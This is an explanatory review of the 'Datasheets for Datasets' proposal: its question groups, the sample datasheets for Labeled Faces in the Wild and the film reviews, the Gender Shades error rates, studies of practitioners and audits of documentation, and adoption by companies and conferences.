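# "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al., 2018–2021): the proposal, its questions and its revisions

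## What the paper proposes and why it borrows from electronics

A datasheet for a machine learning dataset is a document, usually a few pages long, in which the dataset's creators answer a set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they gathered the data, and what others should and should not use it for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every such dataset come with one. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021. The name and the idea come from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for each part they sell.

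Five of the seven authors worked at Microsoft Research when the first draft appeared: Timnit Gebru, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III and Kate Crawford. Daumé was also at the University of Maryland, and Crawford at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Jamie Morgenstern was at Georgia Tech, and Briana Vecchione gave only an email address. The text that matches the published version lists Gebru at Black in AI, an organisation of Black AI researchers, Morgenstern at the University of Washington and Vecchione at Cornell.

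### Datasets, labels and tests

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls machine learning a set of tools for finding the formula that best describes a dataset. This formula is the model. A dataset is a collection of examples, called instances, and in many datasets each instance has a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Developers fit the model to one part of the data, the training set, and then measure how often it is right on a part they held back, the test set.

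Gebru and colleagues wrote one of their two sample datasheets about Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007. It holds 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, with each picture labeled by name. The task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person, so an instance is strictly a pair of pictures. No one who appears in the training pairs appears in the test pairs. Otherwise a model could score well by remembering particular faces, and its score would be a poor guide to how well it compares strangers' faces. For the final result, researchers divide a separate portion of the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until they have tested on every part, and average the ten scores.

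Even a carefully obtained score holds only for data that resemble the test set. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that Labeled Faces in the Wild is 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One face recognition system had reached 97.35% accuracy on this dataset, with no breakdown by race or gender. A system could score that high and still do badly on Black women, because the dataset contains so few of them. If a training set lacks some kind of case, the model doesn't learn to handle it, and the developers won't find out if the test set lacks it too.

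### The case of the gender classifiers

*Gender Shades* itself supplied the drafts with their best-known example. Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and in April and May 2017 they ran three commercial products on the portraits. Each product guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

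| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* gives the highest error rate for darker-skinned women as 33%, which is slightly too low. The nearest match in *Gender Shades* is IBM's 33.1% on the South African portraits alone. Face++ did worse on those portraits, at 36.0%.

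A company that tested its product on IJB-A, a US government benchmark, could easily have missed these disparities. The benchmark was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. IBM's product was wrong on 12.1% of the parliamentarians. If its four error rates carried over to the mix of people in IJB-A, its overall error rate would drop to about 5%, even though it would still fail darker-skinned women just as often.

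None of the three companies disclosed its training data, so the claim that skewed data caused the gap is an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru did test whether image sharpness could explain the gap instead, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included varied skin types. The gap remained, and every mistake Microsoft's product made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. A datasheet for each company's training data would have let outsiders check the most likely cause directly.

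Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). *Saving Face* (2020) later tested a different set of faces and found that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had also faced a public audit, but 19.10 for Clarifai. Outside testing with published results prompted these repairs, so the case is good evidence of the problem but doesn't show that documentation fixes it.

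### What a capacitor's datasheet contains

The first draft reprints a real datasheet from the electronics trade, for a series of miniature aluminium electrolytic capacitors made by Xicon. A capacitor is a small part that stores electric charge and releases it again. The sheet opens with the notable features of the series, such as low impedance (little resistance to alternating current) and a small case, and then turns to numbers:

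- The parts work between −40°C and +85°C.
- Capacitance, measured at 120 Hz and 20°C, lies within 20% of the stated value. A part sold as 100 microfarads may thus measure anything from 80 to 120.
- For parts rated up to 100 volts, the permitted leakage current in microamperes is 0.01 times the capacitance times the rated voltage, or 3 if that is greater, after two minutes at full voltage. A 100-microfarad, 16-volt part may leak 16 microamperes.
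- After 2,000 hours at full voltage and 85°C, the capacitance must still be within 20% of where it started.

A table of dimensions follows (the 16-volt part is 6.3 mm across and 11 mm long), with graphs of how the part's behaviour changes with time, temperature and frequency. The sheet also includes a statement that the part complies with RoHS, a European directive that restricts hazardous substances in electronics. An engineer whose circuit has to run at 100°C can use the sheet to rule out the part before buying one.

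Gebru and colleagues argue that datasets need something similar because, like electronic components, they end up in systems whose purpose is far removed from their own. The same type of capacitor may go into a radio, a train or hospital equipment, and a deviation that seems trivial when the part is tested alone can have dire consequences once it interacts with other parts. Their example from AI is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word. Researchers had found that embeddings trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and had argued that such a bias could lead to discrimination in hiring. An employer who rejected a candidate using software built on those embeddings would be several steps removed from the news articles and would have trouble tracing the fault back to them.

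Which flaws matter also depends on the use. A resistor's temperature range matters far more under high voltage than on a computer's motherboard, and manufacturers specify resistors for the two uses differently. Likewise, a face dataset that is adequate for one purpose may be useless for recognising people from around the world, which requires a representative sample of them.

### How far the analogy holds

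The draft lists reasons why datasheets took hold in hardware (it also looks, more briefly, at cars and drug trials) and acknowledges that two of them barely apply to data. The first is liability. Sellers of components write datasheets partly because they may be liable if a part fails and injures someone, unless the datasheet had ruled out that use. Harm done by an AI system is much harder to trace to a dataset. The second is demand. Hardware builders would never buy a component without a datasheet, whereas machine learning practitioners were already training models on datasets they knew little about, many of them free to download. Dataset creators therefore have much less reason to write datasheets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which still explains datasheets by comparison with electronics, would create an incentive through a rule that an organisation should admit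 no training dataset to its registry without a datasheet.

The other weakness is that the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets* had no detailed measurement standards behind them, and most of the answers are prose. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022), which proposes datasheets for sensors with a built-in model, describes the ordinary hardware datasheet as a performance reference that others can assess independently. Anyone with a meter can check Xicon's 20%, for example. Many such figures rely on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which was founded in 1906 and had about 9,000 standards in force when the paper's first draft appeared, including one on measuring electrical noise in a fixed resistor. Gebru and colleagues argued in 2018 that similarly detailed standards were possible for datasets.

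Manufacturers write the datasheets for their own components, just as dataset creators do for their datasets. Xicon's includes the line "No liability or warranty implied by this information" and relies on the producer's documentation for its environmental compliance. The two kinds of datasheet differ in how far a sceptical reader can check them. Some answers about a dataset are easy to check. The sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as both 5,749 and 5,649, and the first figure is correct, since 1,680 people have two or more pictures and 4,069 have one. But a reader cannot find out by counting whether those people agreed to the use of their photographs, or which uses of the collection would be unwise, and has to rely on the creator's honesty and judgement.

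*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) observed, within about two months of the first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", that a datasheet would mix facts with "more subjective" information, such as possible biases and suggested uses. It also noted that a dataset's creators would write the datasheet, rather than end users or other parties. The label it proposed, modelled on those on food packaging, combines written descriptions with statistics that software computes from the data, and was presented as a complement to datasheets. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) called for common dimensions for comparing datasets, like height, width and volume for objects. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that datasheets improve transparency but, without a scoring scheme, give no consistent way to judge whether one dataset is better than another.

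Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, raise a more basic difficulty, though they do not direct it at the capacitor comparison. They liken a dataset to the simplified model an engineer builds before the real thing, rather than treating it as merely a collection of facts. Such a model emphasises some features of the world and leaves out others, and its usefulness depends on the purpose. If they are right, no list of specifications for a dataset could be complete in the way a capacitor's nearly is. Their remedy comes from software engineering. They propose five documents written over the course of a dataset's development, including a testing report on whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use. An adversarial tester, whose job is to look for failures, has a role in that report. This would provide some of the checking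 that meters and standards provide in electronics.

The published version does not reply directly to the point about measurement, but it does explain why Gebru and colleagues would resist automated answers. They do not intend anyone to automate the writing of a datasheet, because that would defeat their aim of making creators reflect on what they are doing. They also expect the questions to vary with the field and the organisation, which would make a single scoring scheme hard to apply. This is a fair argument against replacing the written answers with computed ones, but not against printing measurements beside them.

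### Whom a datasheet is for

Datasheets have two main goals. The first is to get dataset creators to think carefully about how they make, distribute and maintain a dataset, including the assumptions behind it, the harm it might do and the consequences of its use. The second is to give dataset consumers, meaning anyone who chooses or uses a dataset to train or test a model, enough information to pick a suitable one and avoid misusing it by accident. The first draft added that consumers should be able to understand what a model's score on a dataset means, which the 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild did not make clear.

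A datasheet can serve either goal without the other. Gebru and colleagues wrote their two sample datasheets for datasets they had not made, Labeled Faces in the Wild and a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative. They worked from existing documentation and marked what they could not find as unknown. Such a datasheet can help consumers, but it cannot have changed anything the dataset's creators did. The questions can affect creators' work only if creators read them before collecting any data, which is why the published version arranges its seven groups of questions to follow the life of a dataset. The goals can also conflict, because a team that has thought hard about the faults of its data may have the most to lose by publishing its answers. The first draft warns that details in a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal trouble or bad publicity, or give away a commercial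 advantage.

Reproducibility is a secondary goal of datasheets. Researchers often cannot obtain the data behind a published result, but a datasheet that describes in enough detail how the data were collected would let them build a dataset with similar characteristics and try to reproduce the result.

The published version also names readers who may never train a model: policy makers, consumer advocates, investigative journalists, the people whose data are in the dataset, and the people affected by the resulting models. The parliamentarians in *Gender Shades* were public figures photographed for official websites, but most people whose pictures or words end up in a dataset are private individuals. For them, a published datasheet may be the only way to learn how the creators obtained the material and what they intended it for.

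## The 57 questions, stage by stage

The published version has 57 questions in seven groups. Each group ends with "Any other comments?", which leaves 50 questions on specific topics. Many of these combine several smaller questions, and questions that could be answered with just a yes or no usually include a request for a description.

Gebru and colleagues do not regard the list as compulsory. Creators can skip questions that do not apply, and some that suit academics releasing data to the public matter less to a product team building a dataset for its own company's model. Creators can also add questions. A team working with text, for example, can include those from a similar document that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language datasets in 2018. Creators who cannot answer every question should answer what they can rather than give up on the datasheet.

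### Reading early and answering later

| Group | Questions | When creators deal with them |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | No set time |
| Composition | 16 | Read before collecting data, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 12 | Read before collecting data, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 4 | Read before this work, answer afterwards |
| Uses | 6 | No set time |
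| Distribution | 7 | Answer before distributing the dataset |
| Maintenance | 8 | Answer before distributing the dataset |

Creators who read the questions early can still change their plans. For example, one of the collection questions is whether people who consented can later withdraw. A team that reads it before recording volunteers' voices can give each volunteer a code and use it to find and delete that person's file on request. If the team doesn't read the question until a year later, it may have no way of telling whose voice is whose.

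The lack of a set time hardly matters for the motivation questions, since creators presumably know why they want a dataset before they start on it. It is a weakness for the questions about uses. A team that first thinks about unsuitable tasks after collecting its data can warn people about them, but it is too late to collect better data. Reading the six questions about uses at the start would take very little time.

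The workflow also suits datasets that change only occasionally. Gebru and colleagues recommend issuing an updated datasheet with each new version. They acknowledge that the questions may not work well for datasets that change constantly, and they offer no separate procedure for those.

### Motivation and composition

In the short motivation group, creators state why they made the dataset, including any specific task or gap they had in mind. They also state who made it, on whose behalf, and who funded it, with the name and number of any grant. The questions are mainly meant to make creators put their reasons into words. The funding question is for readers who may want to know whose interests lay behind a research dataset.

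Composition has the most questions, and most of them are meant to inform dataset consumers. Creators describe what the instances represent, how many there are, whether each consists of raw data or features computed from it, and what label it has, if any. They also report missing information, explicit links between instances (such as one user's ratings of several films), recommended splits into training and test data, and known errors or duplicates.

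The hardest of these questions is about sampling. If the dataset is a sample, creators name the larger set it came from, say whether the sample represents that set, and explain how they checked. If it is not representative, they explain why. The companies in the gender classifier audit would have had to say which population their training photographs came from. If they had answered that they used whatever faces they could find online, readers would have had reason to doubt that the sample was representative.

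Another question is whether the dataset depends on material held elsewhere. Some datasets are mostly links to web pages or posts, and they shrink as those pages disappear. Creators therefore say whether anyone guarantees that the material will stay available and unchanged, whether an official archive copy exists, and whether fees or licences apply to the outside material. A researcher can tell from this whether a colleague could repeat an experiment on the same data in five years.

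Creators also state whether the dataset contains confidential material, such as medical records or private messages, or anything that might offend or distress people who view it directly. The second answer matters to people who inspect or label the data by hand, as well as to those who train models on it.

### Collection and preprocessing

The collection questions help creators spot problems before the work begins. The answers help consumers judge the data and also make results easier to reproduce.

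Creators first say whether they observed the data for each instance directly, took it from people's own reports, or inferred it from other data. An age that a person gave in a survey and an age that a model estimated from a photograph look identical in a column of numbers, but a consumer should trust them to very different degrees. For reported or inferred data, creators also say whether they checked it and how.

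They then describe the equipment or software they used, how they validated it, and the sampling strategy, including any sampling probabilities. They say who collected the data, what those people earned, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project and with what outcome. They also report both when the data was collected and when it was created, because a team may spend one week in 2020 downloading news articles written over the previous thirty years. A consumer who knew only the collection date would think the language was much more current than it is.

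Preprocessing covers everything creators do to the data between collecting and releasing it, such as deleting instances, filling in missing values or adding labels. Creators describe these steps and say whether they kept the raw data and whether others can get the software they used. Gebru and colleagues show why this matters with the "bag of words", a common way of reducing a text to a count of each word. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same bag, so it is useless for tasks that depend on word order. If the creators kept the original texts, consumers can use those for such tasks instead.

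### Uses, distribution and maintenance

The questions on uses serve both goals most directly. Creators list how the dataset has already been used, point to any collection of papers that use it, and suggest other tasks it might suit. They then consider whether anything about its contents or history could lead later users to treat some group unfairly or run into legal or financial trouble, and how those users could reduce the risk. Last, they name tasks the dataset should not be used for.

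This last answer is limited because, as Gebru and colleagues admit, no creator can foresee every use. Consumers should therefore not read the absence of a warning as permission. The warnings are most useful when the creators know of a flaw that outsiders could not easily discover.

The distribution questions cover whether the dataset will leave the creators' organisation, how and when, and whether it has a digital object identifier, a permanent reference that still works if the files move. They also cover the licence or terms of use, any restrictions third parties have placed on the material, and any export controls. Creators should answer these questions before release even if the dataset will only circulate inside the company, since another team there may know as little about it as an outsider.

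Under maintenance, creators say who will host the dataset, how to contact them, where they list errors, whether they will issue updates and how they will announce them. They also say whether older versions will remain available. Even after errors are corrected for new projects, someone checking a published result needs the version it was based on, mistakes included. Creators also say whether outsiders can contribute and whether anyone will check those contributions. These questions are meant to make creators plan for maintenance while the project still has staff and money.

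### The nine questions about people

Nine of the 57 questions apply only to datasets that relate to people. Three are in the composition group:

- whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender, and how large each one is
- whether anyone could identify individuals from it, alone or in combination with other data
- whether it contains sensitive data, for example about race, religion, health, sexual orientation, finances or criminal history

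Five are in the collection group:

- whether the data came directly from the people concerned or through a third party such as a website
- whether creators notified those people
- whether they consented
- whether those who consented can revoke that consent
- whether anyone has analysed the dataset's likely effect on them

The ninth, under maintenance, is whether there is a limit on how long creators may keep the data, and how they will enforce it.

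Some of the composition questions are meant to elicit facts relevant to compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, or with similar laws elsewhere. The question about combining data addresses a well-known problem with anonymous records. A row without a name may still identify one person if someone can match the birth date and postcode against another list.

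Creators who answer yes to the questions about notice and consent should also reproduce or link to the exact wording that people saw. This lets readers partly check a claim of consent. They can see whether people agreed to "academic research" or to the training of a commercial face recognition system, but they have to trust that the form is genuine.

Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read "relates to people" broadly, so that it includes, for example, any text written by people. On this reading, the nine questions apply to almost every language dataset, and by the same logic to a collection of computer code, since programmers wrote it. For data taken from the web, many of the answers will be no, because nobody notified the writers or obtained their consent. Creators have to put those answers in writing, but the datasheet does not forbid them from releasing the dataset.

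The question about subpopulations is awkward to answer. To say how many women or Black people a dataset contains, creators need labels for gender and race, which they often lack for good reasons, including people's privacy. Adding the labels makes the dataset more sensitive. The paper does not resolve this conflict, but it suggests that creators of datasets about people may need help from anthropologists, sociologists and others who understand how to collect such data respectfully.

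### A worked example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

The published version includes only one sample datasheet, for film reviews, but the drafts also had one for Labeled Faces in the Wild. That datasheet is a good test of how much a dataset consumer can learn from the answers.

Each of the dataset's 13,233 images is 250 by 250 pixels. The datasheet describes two ways to train on pairs of images. In the restricted setting, developers know only whether the two faces in a pair belong to the same person. In the unrestricted setting, they can also use the names, which lets them form many more pairs. Developers have to report which setting they used, since a system trained on more pairs has an advantage.

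They also report a standard error with their average accuracy over the ten test rounds, calculated as the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by the square root of ten. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and a lead of 0.2 points over another system means very little.

The demographic figures come from a 2014 paper by Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University, not from the dataset's creators. Three crowd workers judged the age, gender and race of the person in each image. From their judgments, the paper estimated that 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White, 8.47% were Black, 8.03% were Asian and only 1.57% were aged 20 or younger. These estimates appeared seven years after the dataset's release, so anyone who chose it earlier had to guess at its demographic balance or count for themselves.

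A company that wants to test a product on teenagers can rule the dataset out from these figures alone. But the figures don't show how many Black women are in the dataset, because the datasheet gives gender and race separately. If the two were unrelated, Black women would make up about 1.9% of the 5,749 people, or roughly 110, but the true figure could be well above or below that. A careful consumer worried about errors would want this number most, because the gender classifiers failed darker-skinned women most often.

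The description of preprocessing helps explain what is missing from the dataset. The Viola-Jones face detector searched news photographs, and an operator removed the false detections and took each person's name from the caption. The datasheet lists no step for recovering faces that the detector missed. According to the datasheet, the detector may make systematic errors by race, gender or age, and it left few side views and few faces seen from above or below. A consumer can therefore expect poor coverage of profile shots, but cannot tell how much of the demographic skew came from the detector and how much from who appears in the news.

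The 2018 draft gives only "Unknown" for who collected the data and how much they were paid. A later version of the datasheet mentions the crowd workers who supplied the demographic labels, but not their pay, and still does not identify the people who collected the photographs.

The answers about the people in the photographs are the weakest part. The answer on consent is a clear no, with the explanation that the images had already appeared in the news. The answer on notification is "Unknown", although the answer about revoking consent, two questions later, includes the statement that was needed here, that nobody explicitly told these people about the dataset. The answer on sensitive data is that the dataset contains nothing confidential because everything came from news stories, but confidentiality has its own question. The examples of sensitive data include biometric data and anything that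 reveals race, so a collection of named faces could well qualify on both counts, even though the photographs were public.

The later version does advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement, which is clear enough for a police department's supplier to act on. The licensing answers are less helpful. Newspapers own the copyright in the images and there is no licence, yet the answer to the question about third-party restrictions is that there are none. An academic might accept this, but a company's lawyers would still have to work out whether it could use the photographs in a product.

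### The film reviews

The second sample datasheet covers a dataset that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University made to study sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable towards its subject. It contains 2,000 film reviews from an internet newsgroup, up from 1,400 in the first releases. The datasheet dates the larger version to 2014, probably a mistake for 2004, when the paper cited for the dataset was published.

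The creators allowed no more than 40 reviews by any one author, so there must be at least 50 authors. The sample is otherwise arbitrary, and nobody tested whether it was representative. A consumer can be fairly confident that a model will not just learn one prolific critic's habits, but has no basis to assume that these reviewers write like film-goers in general.

The labels come from the reviews' star ratings. Out of five stars, four or more counted as positive and two or fewer as negative, and the creators discarded everything in between. A model's score on this dataset therefore shows how well it separates strong praise from strong criticism, and a developer who needs to handle lukewarm reviews would need other data. According to the datasheet, the software also sometimes missed half stars, which affected the negative labels. A review with two and a half stars should have been discarded,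 but it was labeled negative if the software read it as two stars. Without this note, a researcher might waste time trying to explain why a model's predictions didn't match some of the negative labels.

The reviewers presumably knew that their posts were public, but nobody told them about this use of their writing. The raw version of the dataset still contains the names and email addresses they posted under. Gebru and colleagues say that systems trained on these reviews should not make consequential decisions about people without further checks, because what works on film reviews may fail elsewhere.

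This datasheet lists the answer as unknown for four of the six collection questions that apply to every dataset: what tools the creators used, who did the work and for what pay, when they did it, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the project. Gebru and colleagues had picked both of their examples largely because the original documentation was exemplary. If even good documentation leaves out this much about how a dataset was made, outsiders writing a datasheet years later will usually be unable to fill the gaps. Pang and Lee could probably have answered most of those four questions in a few minutes when they made the dataset.

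## What experiments, interviews and audits have found

### An experiment with 23 engineers

The most direct evidence that datasheets help dataset consumers comes from a small experiment in July 2020. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, a fictional job. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to find faces in its camera footage, then recognise repeat offenders and flag suspicious behaviour. Everyone received this brief and 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

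Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned their approach. Boyd then interviewed them, leaving any direct question about ethical or legal issues until the end. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
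| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not open it.

The groups are so small that, even if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least as wide as seven of 11 against four of 12 would turn up by chance in about one experiment in five (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22). The recordings are stronger evidence of a real effect than the counts. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. One participant, who had been skipping answers as irrelevant to the task, reached the statement that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it and responded, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another began to worry about bias while reading how the creators had sampled the photographs, so a plain technical answer can also prompt ethical thought.

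The datasheet may also have affected decisions. All four people who considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset had a datasheet, but one person without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

Asking people about ethical issues also worked, and took much less effort than a datasheet. Eight of the 12 people without a datasheet raised no ethical issues while they worked, but all eight named one once the interview began. They evidently knew about such problems but hadn't treated them as part of the job. Boyd suggests that employers could ask engineers about ethical issues from time to time.

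Some of the conditions favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote it and acknowledged in it that the photographs were mostly of white men, which a real dataset creator might not do. Boyd had also planted several ethical problems in the brief, and the sessions took place during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of "Datasheets for Datasets", sat on Boyd's dissertation committee. Nobody in the experiment made a dataset, so it could not test whether datasheets make creators reflect.

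### Practitioners answering the questions

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of people who make datasets. Two of the five researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had co-written the datasheet proposal. In the summer of 2020 the team interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, had them answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

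The participants thought documentation was useful, particularly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues understand them. But they did not connect the questions to responsible AI, the industry's term for building systems that are fair, safe and respectful of privacy. They paid more attention to whether they had approval to use a dataset than to whether they should use it and what might go wrong. Many struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

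Several participants felt that their code was the best documentation. One said that "the script should capture everything". A script can show exactly how a team filtered its data, but not whether anyone consented or why the team wanted the data. After someone developed a model on a dataset of unrecorded origin, another team designed its own short datasheet to record where data came from.

Ten of the 14 participants chose a streaming dataset, one that grows continuously, although the researchers had asked for static ones. Some were unsure what counted as the dataset. Datasheets are poorly suited to constantly changing data, but most participants at this company apparently worked with that kind of data.

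This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes datasheets make creators reflect, but Heger and colleagues warn against reading the study as an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a 15-page Word document, without adapting it to the team or explaining when to answer each question. The datasets also already existed, so the answers could not change how anyone collected the data. The study shows that people can answer questions about consent and harm as routine paperwork, but it did not test what happens when a team reads the questions before starting work.

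Boyd's participants noticed ethical issues more readily than these practitioners did, but problems are probably easier to see in someone else's dataset. Boyd's engineers were examining a stranger's data for an obviously contentious purpose, while most of the practitioners were describing their own company's internal data, such as event logs and business metrics, whose purpose they took for granted.

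*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews from the same period with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (2021), Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two companies that process data for computer vision and conducted thirty interviews, some with the workers who prepare the data. They want documentation to cover the unequal relationship between the clients who order a dataset and the people who label it. If only the client's engineers write the datasheet, it may well omit things that only the labellers know, such as which categories they found impossible to apply.

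### What public documentation leaves out

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, offers creators a template for a dataset card, a description page that covers many of the same topics as a datasheet. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. But those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

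The cards were weakest on risks. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Yet even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70%.

Yang and colleagues identified sections by their headings, so they would have missed a warning under another heading. They also measured how much creators wrote without checking whether it was true. A good card may attract users, but a creator with many users also has more reason to write one, so either could explain the link with popularity.

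*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly popular ones, with the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The average paper contained information for 19.2 of the fields. Nearly all gave a name, a description and a creator, and more than 90% discussed uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter gave the data collection period, and fewer than a quarter explained what data was missing and how the creators had filled the gaps. A language model produced 500 of the 602 records without human review, so these figures are estimates.

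The high figure for limitations is compatible with the 2.1% on Hugging Face, because a paper counts as covering limitations even if it mentions them only briefly, whereas the earlier audit measured the space they took up. Creators may also put their caveats in the paper and leave them off the card, in which case a consumer who reads only the download page will miss them.

In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) picked ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are short documents that describe trained models, as high-quality examples. They searched the documents' more than 1,200 sentences for information that a software engineer could turn into a requirement, such as a limit on how a dataset may be used. They found plenty, but the documents were repetitive and varied widely in detail. Some answers included promises. The creators of DynaSent,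 a dataset for judging sentiment in reviews, answered the question about a list of errors with "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary". Peng and colleagues counted this as half relevant, because a consumer can rely on the first part but not the second.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a more systematic gap in the documentation of 16 datasets, most of them well-known tests for AI models. The documentation always covered the people the content came from, but never adequately covered the people the results were supposed to be about. For example, a medical test built from professional exam questions may come with a full account of the exams but no indication of which clinicians or hospitals its scores apply to. The datasheet questions could easily leave the same gap, because they ask which tasks a dataset suits, and a creator can answer "medical question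 answering" without mentioning any group of people.

### Unchecked answers and unmeasured quality

The auditors of dataset cards, papers and datasheets all judged the documentation by reading it, without checking the answers against the data or how the creators had collected it. They would therefore have missed a false claim of consent. Gebru and colleagues provide no procedure for such checks either.

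*Datasheets Aren't Enough* argues that a complete datasheet can describe a bad dataset. It proposes DataRubrics, which scores datasets on ten aspects, including their sources, annotators, quality checks and originality. The team scored 100 papers by hand, all submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and used language models to score papers from other conferences. DataRubrics is mainly meant to help overworked reviewers, who may otherwise judge a dataset by its size or the number of languages it covers.

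The complaint is fair, but the remedy has some of the same weaknesses. A score based on a paper still depends on what the creators chose to write, and a model's marks for quality checks don't show whether anyone carried them out. The team also accepts that a dataset "must be judged clearly by its intended purpose", and that a small one may be adequate. A single score would therefore have to change with the purpose, and a reviewer would still need the kind of information in a datasheet to know what that purpose was.

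The paper's account of datasheets is also out of date. Its list of question groups matches the 2018 first draft, which had a group on legal and ethical considerations and none on uses. The published version has a group on uses and no separate legal and ethical one.

Measuring the data itself can reveal faults that a datasheet would miss unless the creators already knew about them. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to questions in DROP, a reading test, and changed their spelling or their date or time format. The official scoring program had marked all the original answers as exact matches, but it accepted only 33.3% of the rewritten ones. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from roughly 36 to 92 percentage points, but even a 36-point drop would be serious. Testing the files could not, however, reveal how much the creators paid the people who wrote the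 questions.

### Adoption by companies, conferences and lawmakers

Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, reported that by 2021 Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot them within product teams, and academics had released several datasets with datasheets attached. They also reported that Google had published a shorter "data card" with its Open Images collection. They did not report how many teams took part or whether the pilots changed any dataset. The work at Microsoft continued in the interview study, and the researchers used its findings to revise a documentation template for practitioners.

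Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that writing a datasheet would always take time, and that organisations would have to adjust their workflows and incentives to allow for it. The practitioners in the interview study complained that the exercise was long, although they had to do it only once. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review of research published since 2019, Appel (2025) concludes that practitioners still make little regular use of datasheets and similar standards, largely because of the effort. Appel also points out that the standards neglect security. A consumer may want to know, for instance, how the creators guarded against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

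Conferences can create an incentive by making documentation a condition of publication. In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors in its datasets track to use datasheets or a similar framework. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* reports that the conference went on to require a licence statement in 2022 and Croissant metadata in 2025. For 2026, Arda and colleagues report, NeurIPS also required Croissant's responsible AI fields, which cover matters such as how creators collected the data and what its limitations are. NeurIPS has thus made several of the datasheet's topics mandatory, but in a different format. In 2025, the main language conferences encouraged documentation but did not require it, while two other large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required neither a datasheet nor a checklist.

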